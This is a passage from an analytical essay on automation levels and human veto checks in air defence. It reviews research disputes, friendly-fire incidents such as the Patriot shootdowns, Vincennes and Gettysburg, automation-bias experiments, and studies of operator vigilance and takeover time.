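| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The two performance results fit the lumberjack effect. The other two results are weaker, since workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and situation awareness narrowly met it. In two experiments, operators reported a higher workload with more automation. Research on cars is similarly divided. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found a suboptimal workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

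The correlations do not measure the size of an effect. The researchers used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so a two-second delay and a complete failure to recover could both produce a correlation of −1.

The meta-analysis also found that the trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. These correlations seem to support the upper limits on automating decisions that the 2000 paper recommended, but the −0.90 is much less secure than it looks. The figures for individual experiments show that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team had conducted both.

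The researchers found no level at which automation helped without a drawback, so they rejected the simple advice that medium levels are best. They advised designers who are seriously concerned about takeovers to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. Slides from a 2021 event at the National Academies contain similar advice, that automation should support diagnosis rather than decisions. According to the slides, this reduces both the benefits of automation and the harm from its failures.

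Jamieson and Skraaning's main objection is that most of the participants were students. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and their results conflict:

- Air traffic controllers performed about the same with more automation as with less, on every measure.
- Airline pilots did better with more automation while it worked, but the meta-analysis had no figures for how they coped when it failed.
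- Military personnel working on routes for uncrewed aircraft, which was not their speciality, did worse with more automation even when it worked.
- Active-duty personnel in a futuristic scenario showed no effect on performance or situation awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may predict performance in simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they see little evidence that the predictions hold in complex work.

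Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system with a computerised aid, which had a manual version and three more automated ones. Jamieson and Skraaning report that situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They did not find the predicted effects on workload or on performance after a valve failed to close.

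In reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

1. The valve failed, but the aid did not. An aid that keeps working may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the experiment did not test what happens when the automation itself fails or gives wrong advice.
2. The measure of situation awareness asked crews which plant readings were important. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed.
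3. The crews themselves reported more problems with being out of the loop as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
4. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in how they handled the failure.
5. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare performance in normal conditions with performance after a failure.

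The first objection is the most damaging because the prediction was about losing the automation, and the crews never lost it. The second is also strong. But Wickens and colleagues do not claim that the experiment supports the lumberjack effect, and they consider its relevance to real workplaces an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

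In a laboratory, researchers can break the automation on purpose and compare several designs under the same conditions, which makes it easier to establish whether the design caused a difference in the results. But students with a few hours of practice lack the habits, procedures and experienced colleagues that might help a professional crew recover. The simulator study includes all of these, and its results are evidence against the assumption that more automation always makes a professional crew less aware. However, it cannot show what the same crew would do if the aid told them to carry out the wrong step. An air defence experiment would need trained crews, automation that sometimes misidentifies a track, and less than a minute for the crew to notice the error.

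The dispute has since moved to what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that overly narrow or broad definitions make it hard to test predictions about how people respond. Three aviation incidents in the article challenge the narrow definition. In some accidents, for example, a faulty sensor feeds bad data to software that then works as written. The pilot has lost reliable help, even though one could say that only the sensor failed.

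A broader definition of failure also makes it easier to count a fault in the surrounding plant as a fair test in their own experiment, but the aid was still giving the crews sound support. If a ship's radar gives the wrong height for an airliner and the software labels it hostile, the crew gets bad advice even though the software works as designed. That failure is closer to what Wickens and colleagues wanted to see tested than a stuck valve is.

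### Kaber's defence of levels

David Kaber, an engineer whose own experiments were among those in the meta-analysis, defended levels in the opening article of a special issue of a human-factors journal. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepted the criticisms that individual experiments conflict and that the models are imprecise, and he wanted research to move from artificial tasks to real workplace problems. But he argued that levels are handy, that researchers have nothing better to offer designers, and that discarding levels without a replacement would be a mistake. He proposed defining them more finely instead. For example, according to a summary by EE World Online, he suggested that level 3 in cars should involve more human monitoring and navigation than SAE's definition does.

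Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model which predicts poorly is not very useful, especially in safety-critical work, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust it. They also doubt that finer levels would help, because the data to test them mostly do not exist and probably never will. When they worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether a crew should deal with many automated agents or a single one that coordinates the rest, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels.

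Others in the debate were less categorical. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. Sheridan, who helped create the original ten-level scale, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science. He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

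Researchers still use levels, including for newer kinds of AI. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers who mean to support a person's decision often automate it by accident, which risks turning the person into a passive supervisor. Levels can help expose this mistake if the designer bases them on what the person actually does. A loan officer who always accepts the computer's suggestion is nominally at level 5, but in practice the computer decides.

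Kaber's defence is most convincing on what the machine should do if an unidentified contact is inside the operating envelope, time has run out and nobody has responded. The alternatives leave that choice open, although an interdependence analysis can improve the officer's chance of recognising a friendly jet and an operating envelope can keep the machine from firing on a quiet night. The difference between levels 5 and 6 states the choice briefly, and a designer can use that distinction without believing that the whole ten-level scale predicts how crews will behave.

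## Does a person with seconds to decide prevent errors?

The choice between levels 5 and 6 matters only if people sometimes use their chance to stop a wrong shot. Supporters of the stakes rule rely on that chance, while supporters of the time rule suspect that an approval given within a few seconds is a reflex. They disagree about the earlier inequality's *r*, the share of the machine's errors that a person catches.

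Both time and evidence affect *r*. A crew that has a full minute but sees only the machine's conclusion can do little except agree with it. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the inquiries give some idea of how much the lack of time and the lack of evidence each contributed.

### The Tornado: a minute, and little to check

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry into the first shootdown, which killed both men aboard. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March.

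1. The pilot began his descent. The flight path now met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions.
2. A symbol on the battery's display showed such a missile coming directly at the crew.
3. The battery sent the track a coded radio challenge. Friendly aircraft answer these automatically through a system called IFF (identification friend or foe), but no answer came. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown.
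4. The crew launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The crew had about one minute to decide, but few ways to test the classification. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery's equipment. The Tornado was one of a pair, and the other aircraft's IFF was working. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an Australian Army article, concludes that a crew with this information would have been more likely to override the machine.

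The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they believed a missile was heading for their own radar, so waiting would have seemed to put their lives at risk. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

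### Ten seconds, fifteen or sixty

Many accounts blame the 2003 accidents on Patriot's automatic mode, in which the machine fires unless an operator stops it. Cummings and colleagues say operators in that mode have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, while Cummings says about 10 in another paper. Neither figure appears in the British summary or the Defense Science Board's unclassified report summary (2005).

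The mode in the Tornado case is uncertain. In the British account, the crew launched the missile after a minute in which they could have declined, which sounds like management by consent. But the summary does not name the mode, and it uses "autonomously" to mean that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The Defense Science Board described the operating protocol during the war as "largely automatic". Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, links both accidents to the automatic mode. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned the Army about that mode in 1992. He therefore knows the system well but also has an interest in showing that his warning was right.

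The one-minute figure has the best source, and it is four to six times as long as the veto times Cummings gives. Fifteen seconds may well be too short to recognise a false target, but that does not explain why the Tornado's crew died.

### The F/A-18: a second look that became a launch

The mode is clearer for the second accident. Hawley explains that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

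On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's control centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher engaged the track at once. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

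The commanders had added a human check, but it failed because the order to make the launchers ready had a different effect in automatic mode. While the launchers were on standby, the arrangement worked much like level 5. The order moved it to level 6 or higher, and the director either did not know this or forgot it in the rush.

He may also have been falsely reassured by a second report. Two batteries reported an incoming missile, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten version of a news report on the American inquiry. If the same interference had misled both radars, the second report did not confirm the first.

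A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, so there was still one chance to prevent the accident. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, reasoning that he had enough evidence by then. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). White's father said the missiles reached the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time, someone would have had to notice an unintended launch, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and send the abort command.

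The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot made no more launches in that war, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask another service for permission, and in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. A human approval step can prevent wrong shots by preventing nearly all shots, so *r* has to be a net figure.

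### Knowing where the machine fails

The crews also lacked information about the machine itself. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not include the test results. The Army's own board criticised that training for its emphasis on "rote drills". A crew that knew Patriot could mistake a descending aircraft for an anti-radiation missile would have had a reason to double-check this symbol.

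The Defense Science Board thought the automatic protocol would suit heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties through the same airspace. The board recommended more operator involvement and control. That is sound advice for a crew in crowded, friendly airspace, provided they also get the evidence they need to disagree with the machine.

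People without such evidence make the same kind of mistake even when no automated launcher is involved. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery.

### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong reports

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system were largely correct and showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian IFF code. But people in the ship's combat centre reported that it was descending towards them and transmitting a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

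Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the Navy found that an operator had probably left his IFF equipment pointed at the airliner's departure airport, where it picked up the wrong code from a military aircraft. Aegis had the correct altitude, but the large displays did not show it, so the crew had to compare successive readings on a small screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats at high speed, a year after an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark. Captain Will Rogers had a little under four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

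The investigators attributed the false reports partly to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people fit new information to what they already expect. An officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the investigation but doubted that the crew's mistakes had been decisive, since the aircraft was flying towards a ship in combat and did not answer warnings.

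Even so, this is the best single case against the belief that having a person in the loop is in itself a safeguard. The recorded altitude and code were better evidence than the captain had, though a machine using them might still have fired, depending on its rules.

The captain of the frigate USS Sides, some miles away, correctly judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. He was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading for his ship, so waiting was less dangerous for him and he had more attention to spare.

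### What better displays achieved

After the Vincennes incident, the US Navy funded Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme on training and decision support that began in 1990. Its researchers found that experienced officers mostly recognise a familiar pattern, or build a story that explains the evidence, and then act on it, rarely comparing options.

The display they designed supported this way of thinking and made it easier to notice a story that did not fit. One panel plotted a track's altitude and speed over time, so an officer could see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing. Another listed the evidence for and against each explanation of the track and the assumptions an officer would have to make to believe it, but the display left the choice to the officers.

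The researchers tested a prototype with pairs of experienced naval officers in simulated scenarios. With the new display, the officers identified critical contacts earlier, needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. If the display had only made officers more cautious, they would have taken fewer defensive actions. But the tests were small and gave officers minutes to decide, so the results do not show that evidence panels help someone who has ten seconds.

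### The Gettysburg: a decision without knowing what was broken

On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes extensively from the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship's crew mistook the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew had some reason to expect missiles, because the Houthis had fired drones and cruise missiles at the group that night, earlier than the crew anticipated. As in the earlier example, an object moving at 300 m/s could be a missile or a friendly jet.

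Nearly every source of evidence that could have corrected them was impaired:

- The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently. The people on watch did not know it was not working, so they could mistake the lack of a friendly reply for information about the aircraft.
- The data link that shares aircraft positions between units had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding hours and days.
- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.
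- The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.

Other people's calls to cease fire also failed to stop the firing because they went unheard or were ignored. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that by the time commanders saw what was about to happen, it was too late for "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. The ship had operated with its group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes.

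The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither responsible nor prudent", given all the information available to him, and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. So they believed a human check could have worked that night, although the captain had low awareness of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy later found the same IFF software fault on other ships.

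A month before the accident, Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared Patriot with Aegis, the system aboard the Gettysburg, in a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They thought the Navy's doctrine and training kept people more firmly in charge than the Army's did. One accident does not refute the comparison, but it shows that a service can leave its captains badly informed even when it keeps them in charge.

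| | What triggered the launch | Time to decide | Why the check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vincennes, 1988** | The captain's decision | A little under 4 minutes | People misreported largely correct data |
| **Tornado, 2003** | The crew launched (mode uncertain) | About 1 minute | No IFF reply, no wider air picture, training to trust the system |
| **F/A-18, 2003** | The machine, once a launcher was ready | Unpublished; under 10 seconds to abort | A false track, and an order whose effect the director misunderstood |
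| **Gettysburg, 2024** | The captain's decision | Minutes at most | Faulty IFF that the watch did not know about |

A shortage of time does not by itself explain any of these four accidents. If each crew had had twice as long and the same evidence, the Tornado might have survived, because the system would probably have changed its classification of the aircraft. It is much less clear that extra time alone would have saved the others.

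*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of the human role in air defence, includes the case that comes closest to a pure time problem. Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. One of their commanders said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The operator was supposed to get approval but could not reach his superiors, and he fired. Bad evidence contributed here too. According to Iranian investigators, the crew had moved the unit without realigning it properly, so the airliner appeared to come from the wrong direction.

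In the 2026 campaign against Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and was investigating the cause. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the missiles. If that is right, a pilot, not an automatic ground system, made the mistake three times in one engagement. Without details of what the pilot saw and how long he had to decide, the case provides little evidence about human checks on machines.

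### Experiments with wrong advice

Accidents combine time pressure with fear, broken equipment and poor training. In an experiment, researchers can hold most of these factors constant and deliberately make the machine fail.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a much-cited experiment in 1999 in which students steered, watched gauges and responded to events in a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

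The first result looks worse for the aid than it may be. Suppose an aid announces all but 5 per cent of events, and people respond correctly whenever it does. They then miss

0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 per cent of all events, which is fewer than the 3 per cent they would miss without it. The aid does harm overall only if it overlooks more than about 7 per cent of events (0.03 / 0.41). People can become much less watchful and still do better with the machine than alone.

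The second result is more relevant to approving a shot. If people follow wrong advice 65 per cent of the time, they reject it 35 per cent of the time, so *r* is at most 0.35. With a machine that errs once in a thousand decisions, checking would be worthwhile once an error was about 2,900 times as harmful as a check, compared with 2,000 times when *r* was one half. For a missile that might hit an airliner, a check that catches one error in three is still worth having if there is time for it, but it does not make the system safe.

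Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a related simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots received a false engine-fire message that no other instrument supported, and shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing other signs of a fire, although there had been none. Further experiments found that a second crew member did not reliably reduce such errors, which weakens the case for making a weapon safer by adding another approver. People who expected to justify the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors.

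None of these experiments closely resembles a missile attack. The students had little training, the pilots were not under fire, and other instruments showed the correct information. The experiments may overestimate how well people would prevent errors in air defence, since the Tornado's crew had no accurate gauge to consult.

### How many things one person can check

The number of objects a person must supervise also limits performance. In the simulated Tomahawk experiment described earlier, performance fell at 16 missiles. Cummings and colleagues report that operators with 16 missiles also knew less about the situation and had almost no idle time. New targets arrived every four minutes in the slow condition and every two in the fast one, and each combination of missile count and tempo had results from 13 or 14 people. Studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

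Operators did not have to fly the missiles by hand, so their workload came only from supervision and planning. The experiment did not measure whether they caught the computer's mistakes, and two minutes is a long time in missile defence. But it suggests that a veto may fail because the operator is looking at the wrong track, even if the time allowed for each track seems adequate. The results do not support the assumption that 16 separate 15-second vetoes are as reliable as one.

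Displays can reduce that burden, but they can also make the problem harder to understand. In preliminary work on another task, matching missiles to missions, military users tried two designs. One filtered the data lightly and left the details visible. The other summarised the data graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices. Users found that the detailed version required too much work and the summary did not let them understand the problem fully. A crew with seconds to act may not have time to read the evidence that would reveal an error.

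### When the adviser is an AI

AI decision aids broaden the same question because they can advise on matters that older systems left to people. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how the public would use such advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). In a survey, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made an initial choice, received a recommendation attributed to either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer.

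People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. If military crews follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could increase their overreliance. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and a trained air-defence crew may behave differently.

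In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images of targets and asked them to judge whether each was an enemy combatant or a civilian. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a person is right 75 per cent of the time, random advice disagrees half the time, and the person gives way in 60 per cent of disagreements. The person then reverses 30 per cent of all judgments. Final accuracy is

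0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60.

The person started with useful knowledge and lost more than half of their advantage over a coin toss. The experiment shows that people who have no way to judge the quality of an AI's advice cannot be relied on to filter it. It does not show that people should ignore an AI, because the same willingness to change their minds would have helped if the advice had been good.

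In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers told him they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

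If the officers' description is accurate, the check could catch an error only when the system had marked a woman. It would miss every man whom the system had wrongly identified as a militant. More time would not have improved the check, because the officers were not looking for evidence of whether the target was a militant, which was the point most likely to be wrong.

### The errors that leave no record

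This evidence probably makes human checks look worse than they are, because investigators study accidents, in which any check has already failed. When an operator corrects a wrong classification, there is usually no inquiry and often no public record.

Accident records don't show what share of a machine's errors crews catch. Two units that each shoot down two friendly aircraft in a month have the same record, even if crews in one stopped 18 of the 20 shots the machine wrongly proposed (90 per cent) and crews in the other stopped neither of two. In 2003, two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft. That rate of 18 per cent led Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, to ask Hawley's laboratory for an assessment. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the same two losses are one in about 20,500. Neither figure includes the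 wrong engagements that crews stopped.

A few successful checks are on record. According to a Business Insider article that Ubiratã Online reposted, the Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft on the night of the shootdown but did not fire. In 1988 the captain of the Sides correctly judged that the airliner was not a threat. Perhaps the most famous example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received computer warnings of five incoming American missiles in September 1983. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because ground radar did not confirm the warning.

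Petrov had minutes to decide, and his job was to report an attack, not to stop an automatic launch. Unlike the Tornado's crew, he also had knowledge from outside the system that made its conclusion implausible. None of the three cases is a documented example of a person vetoing an automatic launch within 10 or 15 seconds. This is only weak evidence that such vetoes are rare, because armed forces have little reason to publish them.

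To measure how often crews catch the machine's errors, a navy could run exercises that include 50 friendly aircraft the machine wrongly labels as missiles. If crews stopped 40 of those engagements, the estimated catch rate would be 80 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 67 to 89 per cent. The navy would also have to include real threats and count how many the crews wrongly let through, because a crew that rejected every engagement would score perfectly on the first test.

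Patriot's history suggests that such tests would give unwelcome results. After 2003, the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications and included incidents like the two shootdowns in their training. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when unscripted events put operators in situations they had not trained for.

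## Can people stay ready through long calm periods?

A crew that stops most wrong shots in an exercise, where everyone knows that something will happen, may do much worse at four in the morning after weeks of quiet nights. On most real watches nothing happens, and the people who are supposed to step in have had very little to do for hours.

Every view in this debate relies to some degree on people staying ready through long calm periods. Even under the time rule, someone has to take over when the machine fails or meets a situation outside its operating envelope.

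Long calm periods can make people less ready in four ways. Attention to a display declines, bored people turn to something else, people who aren't doing the work lose track of the situation, and over months they lose the skill to do it. The evidence differs for each, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic case that automation weakens the people who back it up is Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about process plants. It runs roughly as follows:

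1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes abnormal conditions.
2. The operator now rarely controls the process by hand. Manual skill fades without use, especially the fine timing, and so does knowledge of how the plant behaves.
3. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant. The job then needs more skill than usual, and the operator has less.

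The most reliable systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may therefore require the most spending on training. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of automated plants relied on skills they had learned in manual plants, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that monitoring is a poor job for people. If a computer decides faster than a person and uses more data, the person cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

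For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she accepted the time rule and added that engineers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. In her view, they should not build the plant if they can't do this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A navy cannot easily follow the last part of this advice, because its enemies build the missiles it has to defend against.

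Barry Strauch had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. His 2017 tribute to the paper, also called *Ironies of Automation*, concluded that the problems were still unresolved. But the original paper relies mostly on reasoning and has few measurements, so each step of its argument needs its own evidence.

### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators on anti-submarine patrols could keep watch before they started missing targets. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank clock face in small steps, once a second. The person watching had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double step, which happened 12 times in each half-hour of a two-hour session.

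In results Mackworth published after the war, people missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second, 27 per cent in the third and 28 per cent in the fourth. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work for her claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. His figures are less drastic. People still caught 72 per cent of the signals at the end, and most of the loss had occurred by the second half-hour, so someone who has been watching for two hours does only slightly worse than someone who has been watching for one.

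How well people spot targets depends on how rare the targets are, as well as on how long people have been watching. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching simulated X-ray images of luggage missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when one bag in a hundred did. Hostile missiles appear far less often than that on almost any ship's radar.

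Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines over time. According to Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people, take away their sense of control, and may not resemble those in real workplaces. Warm and colleagues argue that automation itself makes a decline more likely, however good the display, because it turns active controllers into monitors. An earlier study of drone control by Warm's group found such a decline. A better display might solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, but on Warm's view the operator also needs something to do.

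The obvious engineering solution is an alarm, which Bainbridge also recommended. A loud alarm is much harder to miss than a double step on a clock. Vigilance therefore matters most for noticing events the alarm does not cover, such as an aircraft's unannounced change of course, and for noticing that the alarm has stopped working.

### Boredom and distraction

An operator can also stop watching. Shifts on the Predator, an armed American drone, could last up to 12 hours. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* quotes a former squadron commander on missions spent watching one suspected hiding place for days, weeks or even months.

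*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which each participant spent four hours supervising four simulated vehicles that searched for targets largely by themselves. The system prompted participants for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. They could read, eat, talk or use the internet, and cameras recorded what they did.

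On average, participants spent almost half of the time distracted. The task required input only 5 per cent of the time, according to MIT News, but they made extra work for themselves and were busy for 11 per cent. Those who intervened more found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles were worse at tracking targets already found, because the interventions disrupted the automation's plans.

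The best performer spent most of the session paying attention to the screen. The second-best scored only 1 per cent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the time, and checked back at regular intervals. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session. Mastracchio and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently.

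MIT News went further and reported that operators performed better with a little distraction. The experiment cannot show that, because nobody assigned participants to be distracted or not. Across the whole group, people who paid more attention tended to score slightly better. New targets also appeared only about once an hour, and responding a few minutes late only lowered the score. A person who glances at the screen every five minutes would do well on this task but would miss most of the 58 seconds in the earlier missile example.

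Choosing the right people may help. Conscientiousness was common among the top performers, but Cummings told MIT News that conscientious people might be good at watching a reactor and yet hesitate to fire a weapon.

### Losing track of the situation

An operator can look at the screen throughout a watch and still not be ready to take over. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has not had this preparation and must decide on minimal information.

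Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a simulated navigation task. An expert system gave people one of five levels of help with decisions, from none to full automation, and then failed. People who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions after the failure than people who had worked by hand. They had noticed about as much of the information on the screen but understood less of it. Intermediate levels, which left people some part in the decision, reduced the loss. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

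Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. An older experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Strauch describes, found a similar effect on noticing faults: people detected a system's failures better when they had been controlling it by hand than when they had been monitoring automation. (The 2014 meta-analysis discussed earlier points the same way on average.)

Research on automated cars has produced the most measurements of how long it takes to get back into the loop. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Single drivers vary a great deal too. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when nothing urgent was happening:

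| What the driver was doing | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the car | 2.0 s | 4.6 s | 25.7 s |
| Reading | 3.2 s | 6.1 s | 21.0 s |

Designing for the median driver would leave half of all drivers too little time. International rules for automated lane-keeping normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. Ten seconds would have been plenty for most of these drivers, but not enough for the slowest. The rule works even for slow drivers because the car can stop, but a ship under attack has no equivalent fallback.

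Hurrying people does not solve this. When Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers five seconds' warning of an obstacle instead of seven, the drivers acted sooner but generally made worse decisions and checked their mirrors less. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that, after taking the wheel, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

Suppose an air-defence crew needs 12 seconds to judge a track when it already understands the situation, and 40 seconds to regain that understanding after a quiet spell. It then needs 52 of its 58 seconds to judge one missile. A second missile would take another 12 seconds, leaving the crew 6 seconds short. The 40-second figure comes from driving and may be far off for a warship, but the time budget should include recovery time, however long it is. An exercise that starts with a fully alert crew will not measure it.

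### Losing the skill itself

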